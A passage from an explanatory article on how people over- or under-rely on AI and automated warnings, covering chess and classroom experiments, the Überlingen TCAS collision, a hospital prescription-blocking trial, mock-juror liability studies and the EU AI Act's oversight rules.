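A system can also flag a decision as important without recommending an answer. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, describes an experiment in which Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested both approaches on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they played without help.

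Showing players the best move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Flagging the moment improved the immediate move by less but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

The researchers call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect and think that players who received a move put less thought into the position. One player admitted to getting lazy. Another possible cause is that a move is judged optimal on the assumption that optimal moves will follow, as Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A sacrifice that wins for a computer can lose for a player who doesn't see how to follow it up. Similarly, the drug that is best for a patient in theory may be a poor choice if the clinic can't do the blood tests it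 requires.

Experts gained more than 70% as much from flags as from seeing the move. Novices gained less from flags and often needed more explicit help. A clinic might therefore show experienced doctors which finding needs attention and give new staff a specific next step.

The AI's moves were highly accurate, so the experiment did not measure how often players would accept a bad one. A false flag wastes time but doesn't give people a wrong answer to copy. A correct flag can still fail if the person looks and sees nothing wrong. Some of the Norwegian mammograms discussed earlier had marks in the right place, but even radiologists who knew about the cancer saw too little there to justify a recall.

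### Lessons in scepticism

Schools and employers often try to prevent over-reliance by teaching people that AI makes mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then tried eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT, and half of the solutions were wrong. The reported percentages imply these counts.

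| Error | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 37 of 76 (49%) | 38 of 68 (56%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 28 of 76 (37%) | 13 of 68 (19%) |

The small difference in acceptance of wrong advice could be due to chance. Rejection of correct advice nearly doubled, and that difference was statistically significant.

The study's design may have exaggerated how often students rejected ChatGPT's advice. Students first chose whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they said no, the researchers removed that answer and students had to choose from the other four. A student who only wanted to work through the puzzle before deciding was therefore counted as rejecting the advice. The lesson may have encouraged students to work through the puzzle first.

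Rejecting wrong advice also did not help students much. They found the right answer in only 22 of the 69 cases where they rejected it. Even a lesson that made them reject all the wrong advice would have left many puzzles unsolved.

A general warning raises the threshold for accepting advice without improving discrimination, because it applies equally to every answer. Suppose a student accepts any ChatGPT answer that seems plausible enough, which includes 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. After a lesson on ChatGPT's mistakes, she raises her standard for every answer and might then accept 50% of the correct ones and 16% of the wrong ones. She is no better at telling them apart (her d′ is 1 before and after the lesson), because she hasn't learned which answers are wrong. If ChatGPT is right 80% of the time, she now rejects about seven more wrong answers per 100, but also about 27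 more correct ones.

Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their result, because such an aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong advice. But that acceptance did fall by seven percentage points, and an experiment with 36 students can't reliably distinguish a small fall from a larger one. Decision times also fit a change in threshold, since students who took longer tended to accept less wrong advice and reject more correct advice.

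A more specific warning could work better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced their over-reliance on it. Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt the system more in some cases than in others, if they can recognise unfamiliar data. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that 85% accuracy on a standard benchmark may mean little to an ordinary user, and proposes simpler summaries of how a system is likely to perform.

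Practice may also help. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. There, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it and revised it if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

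| Behaviour | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Rejected a good prompt | 26% | 21% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

The difference for good prompts could be due to chance. This is a better pattern than in the Estonian experiment, but d′ was not significantly higher among pupils who had attended (0.53 compared with 0.28). Those pupils scored slightly higher on the science problems, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

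When pupils who had not attended the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers tended to get worse. Pupils who had attended could rewrite a good prompt without making their answers worse. The workshop may therefore have helped by teaching pupils what to do when they had doubts. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly assigning individual pupils, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also measured acceptance of prompts, which is not the same as acceptance of the chatbot's answers.

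### Advice that is quick to check

In two of the Estonian puzzles, a quick check could have kept students from accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. In one, four girls were aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, and two particular pairs of ages each had to add up to a multiple of five. ChatGPT's proposed ages gave totals of 26 and 22. A student could have caught the mistake with one addition, but 21 of the 36 accepted the answer. In the other puzzle, a lion was in one of three rooms, and only one of the signs on the doors was true. ChatGPT correctly chose the third room. Students could have confirmed this by rereading the signs as if the lion were there, but 16 rejected the answer.

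In both cases, the student only had to put the answer back into the question. A display could make this easier by showing each proposed total beside the rule that it must be a multiple of five.

Checking advice helps people avoid both rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice, because the result of the check depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose someone receives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and accepts 70% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The table compares three ways of changing these rates.

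| Change | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 10 |
| A warning lowers all acceptance by 20 percentage points | 40 | 6 |
| Encouragement raises all acceptance by 20 percentage points | 8 | 14 |
| A quick check settles half of the cases | 12 | 5 |

Some evidence suggests that people are better at deciding when to follow advice if they can check it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. A source lets people compare the answer with something outside the system, whereas an explanation comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. Checking also helped in the simulated chemical plant, where students almost stopped ignoring alarms once they could quickly inspect each container.

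Advice is quicker to check when it makes one claim at a time and points to the exact evidence. A link to a 60-page guideline is much less useful than the sentence that gives the dose limit. A drug alert could show that sentence next to the patient's latest kidney result and its date, so the doctor can see whether the limit applies. An AI code reviewer warning that a function accepts negative quantities could attach a test that calls the function with −3. If the test fails, the programmer has evidence of the bug without having to trust the reviewer.

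Checking an AI's advice has to take much less effort than the original task and use evidence that the person can judge. Most doctors can quickly look at a highlighted patch on a scan, but only those who can read the scan can judge what it shows. Some advice can't be checked quickly. Nobody can confirm today that a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow, so a nurse who receives that prediction has to rely on the patient's current signs and on how often similar predictions have come true.

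## Rules, follow-up and legal liability

Even with better displays and training, one person can still reject a correct warning. A hospital, an airline or a security team can also set rules for what happens when that person disagrees with the system. The table lists these rules from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What happens when someone rejects a warning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The person gives a reason and carries on | People in a hurry may enter anything that closes the window |
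| Audit | Colleagues later review a sample of the overrides | The review comes too late for those patients |
| Second reader | Another person decides whether the override stands | It takes staff time, and both people may make the same mistake |
| Block | The software stops the action until the person obtains an exception | It delays people who are right |
| Compliance | The person must obey, with very few exceptions | The system's mistakes go through |

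### Records, audits and second readers

A recorded reason is most useful when it states a fact that someone else can verify, such as that the patient has taken the same drug before without a reaction. A reviewer can't check "clinical judgment." Even a record without a reason helps. In the German mammography study, researchers could count the rejected alerts because the software made radiologists accept or reject each one.

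Suppose a hospital's software gives 1,000 warnings, 150 of them correct, and doctors override 60 of the correct ones and 765 of the false ones. An auditor who reads 100 of the 825 overrides at random should find about seven mistakes. That is enough to show which kinds of warning doctors most often get wrong, but not to judge one doctor. The auditor should also sample the 175 warnings that doctors acted on, of which 85 were false. If auditors question doctors only about overrides, doctors have a reason to accept every warning. Penda's count of unresolved red alerts created the same incentive.

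A second doctor can catch a mistake before it does harm. In the next table, a second doctor reviews every override and, like the first, rejects 40% of correct warnings and 90% of false ones. As in the third section, B is the benefit of acting on a correct warning and C is the loss from acting on a false one. The last two columns give the net gain in units of C.

| Rule | Correct warnings acted on | False warnings acted on | If B is 20 times C | If B is 5 times C |
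|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first doctor decides | 90 | 85 | 1,715 | 365 |
| A second doctor reviews overrides | 126 | About 162 | About 2,360 | About 470 |
| Doctors must comply | 150 | 850 | 2,150 | −100 |

Using a second doctor gives the best result in both columns if the 825 extra reviews aren't counted. If B is 20 times C, compliance becomes the better rule once the burden of each review exceeds about a quarter of C. The example also assumes that the two doctors make mistakes independently, but people looking at the same faint shadow often don't, and a second doctor who knows the first one's decision may agree with it for that reason. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial dismissed nearly all the flags that only the AI had raised, even after discussing them together.

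### The Überlingen collision

Pilots work under the strictest of these rules. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which uses fixed logic, not AI. When two aircraft are in danger of colliding, it tells the pilots how to change height. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. At almost the same moment, a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend, and he repeated the order 14 seconds later. One crew member pointed out the TCAS instruction, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They obeyed the controller, according to AIN's *German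 collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend.

Eight seconds before the aircraft collided, the Tupolev's crew received a system instruction to climb faster. The official report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records 71 deaths.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to reject the correct advice. Pilots normally obey controllers, and the rules did not make clear which instruction took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international regulations ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised training and safety management at Skyguide, the controller's employer.

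They concluded that the only workable procedure was for the crew to follow TCAS without delay and then tell the controller, because discussing the instruction first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. The rule is now explicit. According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, pilots must follow the instruction unless a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

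### Whether pilots comply

Clarifying the rule did not make pilots follow it reliably. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, studied a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. The study, *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), reported that eight seconds after the first instruction, crews had followed it correctly in only 38% of cases. In 34%, the aircraft was moving opposite to the required direction.

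The researchers' first method exaggerated the problem by counting some correct responses as flying the wrong way. For example, an aircraft might be descending at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells the crew to climb. International standards allow the pilot five seconds to react. In the next three seconds, a normal manoeuvre changes the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet a minute, so eight seconds after the instruction the aircraft is still descending at about 550 feet a minute.

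*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's limits. By that measure, pilots followed 55% of instructions and went the wrong way in 1%. The table combines the paper's counts for each type of instruction.

| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270) | Level off (624) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 65% |
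| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No response | 23% | 2% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 0% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% |

False alarms do not explain this pattern well. TCAS often issues level-off instructions when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards assigned heights that are safely 1,000 feet apart. Many of these instructions are unnecessary, yet pilots followed them more often than instructions to climb or descend.

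The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons. In a separate survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots reported not following 15% of instructions, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Overruling the system for that reason is risky because a pilot may be watching the wrong aircraft, or the other crew may be about to change height on their own system's instruction.

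Michalski and Drozdowski's figures for the closest encounters imply that aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically when crews followed an instruction to climb or descend, 280 feet when they did not respond, and 100 feet when they went the wrong way. Only seven crews followed the instruction and only two went the wrong way, so these averages are rough. They are consistent with the conclusion of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, that failing to follow TCAS seriously reduces its safety benefit.

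### When a duty to obey makes sense

The strongest argument for the aviation rule is that the two planes' collision-avoidance systems coordinate their instructions. A pilot who overrules one system can cause a collision when the other crew responds correctly, as happened at Überlingen. Even a pilot with excellent judgment can't know what the other crew will do unless everyone follows the same rule.

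Pilots also have no time for the quick checks that work well elsewhere, and the controller who disagrees may have less information than the system. Kaminski-Morrow reported in FlightGlobal, four years after the collision, that controllers became aware of fewer than 40% of documented instructions. Obeying a false instruction usually does little harm, and IATA advises crews to return to their assigned height once the danger has passed. With hundreds of lives at stake, the threshold for acting is therefore very low.

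These instructions are also rare enough that alert fatigue is unlikely. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one about every eight years. But this also means pilots get little practice. EUROCONTROL found that regular simulator sessions with unannounced instructions made pilots less likely to ignore them.

Software that recommends hospital referrals meets few of these conditions. The clinician has examined the child and can repeat the oxygen reading, and an unnecessary referral may cost the family several days' income. Nobody else's safety depends on the clinician doing exactly what the software advised.

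### An alert that blocked a prescription

Hospitals have tried blocking drug combinations that are nearly always a bad idea. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of this approach that Strom and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006. The alert followed a fixed rule and concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

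The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, which was already normal practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

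| Result | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Treatment delayed or missed because of the alert | 4 patients | – |

The block changed behaviour far more than most of the displays and lessons in the previous section did. But clinicians still reordered the drug after 43% of alerts, and the effect weakened after the first three months.

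The researchers checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got it as protection against infection. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

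We don't know whether stopping the alert was better for patients. The 194 alerts concerned 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had their treatment delayed. The two groups' responses differed by 44%. If the block spared that extra share of the 52 patients from the combination, it kept about 23 people off it. The block would then have been worthwhile unless a delay was, on average, more than about six times as harmful as taking both drugs. The trial did not count how many patients bled, so nobody can compare those harms from its results.

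The main measure is also flawed because it counted every abandoned order as the "desired response", even when the clinician had been right to prescribe the drug. A hospital that relied on this measure alone would have recorded a large success and missed the four delays.

A block therefore works best where there are few legitimate exceptions and the hospital can list them in advance. Clinicians also need to be able to override it in seconds, with an audit afterwards, because the patients most likely to need an exception may also be the sickest.

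### What mock jurors think of overruling AI

Doctors who override a warning also have to consider how a court might judge that decision. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, who read about a radiologist being sued over a missed brain bleed in one case and a missed lung cancer in the other. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient or the family.

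| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) compares cases where the AI flagged the condition with cases where it also missed it. The comparison with no AI is more useful for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. Compared with having no AI, a correct flag that the radiologist rejected raised the share of verdicts against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI also missed the condition, the verdicts did not differ significantly from those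 without AI.

Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the penalty in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the share fell by less than six points, which could be due to chance. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right until they hear otherwise (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

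Error rates can also mislead jurors. If half of the flags are false, a flagged scan still has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is far above any sensible threshold for taking a second look. The error rate makes an honest disagreement with the AI more understandable, but it does not excuse a radiologist who barely glanced at the scan.

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people assign blame. In a follow-up with 282 participants, the AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist rejected. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Penn State Health News' *How AI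 integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that participants were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read once, but the counts above work out to 41%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a second reading from the effect of the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either way, recording a first reading takes more of the radiologist's time, but it also gives the hospital the unaided answers it needs to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

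Real trials may turn out differently, because participants read a short description and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely reaction in mind. Jurors also do not always favour doctors who follow convention. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, in which doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give nonstandard treatment fared better than many would expect.

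### Needless tests and deference

Some legal pressure could be useful because a clinician who counts only her own interests dismisses too many warnings. The risk of a lawsuit gives her a personal reason to care about the patient's loss. That could lower her threshold for acting to 5%, which was the right threshold in the earlier example when everyone affected was counted.

Fear can also push her threshold too low. If she treats a missed diagnosis as 200 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, her threshold falls to about 0.5%. She then orders tests for patients with a 1% or 2% chance of disease, for whom testing does more harm than good on average. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. His colleague Grayson Baird points out that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests and everyone shares the expense.

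Simply deferring to the AI can be more dangerous than ordering a test, which at least checks whether the AI was right. In the brain bleed case, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which can be disastrous if the brain is bleeding. But many stroke patients urgently need that drug, and a radiologist who accepted a false AI warning to avoid a lawsuit could cause a patient to go without it.

The experiments included only cases in which the radiologist was wrong, so they can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed someone by following an incorrect AI flag. They do suggest that the legal pressure is uneven. Participants punished radiologists for rejecting a correct flag, but did not punish them significantly more for agreeing with a wrong all-clear than for making the same mistake without AI. A radiologist who learned from these verdicts would dismiss fewer flags but have no new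 reason to double-check an examination that the AI called normal.

### The proposed liability shield

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for the product's harmful errors.

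Its case is strongest where the doctor cannot check the AI. For example, a system might recommend a reasonable treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor might have no way to see what was missing. The law may still hold the doctor responsible. In an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A company can therefore use the doctor's right to overrule the software as a defence, even if the doctor had little practical chance to do so.

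The shield would not obviously help a doctor who rejects a correct warning, because the AI product did not cause the resulting injury. It could even make deference more attractive, since it would protect doctors who follow bad advice but not those who overrule good advice. Protecting doctors who document a reasonable disagreement would avoid this imbalance. The demand for performance data might also help, since error rates made the mock jurors' judgments less harsh and help doctors decide which warnings to doubt.

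The American Medical Association (AMA) wants doctors to keep the final decision. In June 2026 it adopted policies calling for audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

### What oversight law requires

European law directly addresses one of the two errors, relying too much on AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical products. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

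It also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule protects people from false matches, but it makes wrongly rejecting a correct match more likely, because either person can block it. If each person independently rejected 10% of correct matches, the pair would reject 19%.

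Article 14 has no matching provision about under-reliance. Its requirements on understanding and interpretation should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, since a clinician who knows where a system is reliable has less reason to dismiss it there. But a hospital could satisfy the article even if its staff, who understand automation bias and can override the software, ignore most of its correct warnings.

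The EU AI Act aims to protect people from the harm that AI systems cause. Overseers must be free to reject a system's output, so a general duty to obey it, like the one for pilots, would be hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Hospitals could use those logs to audit overrides, but the Act does not require them to count the correct warnings that staff rejected.
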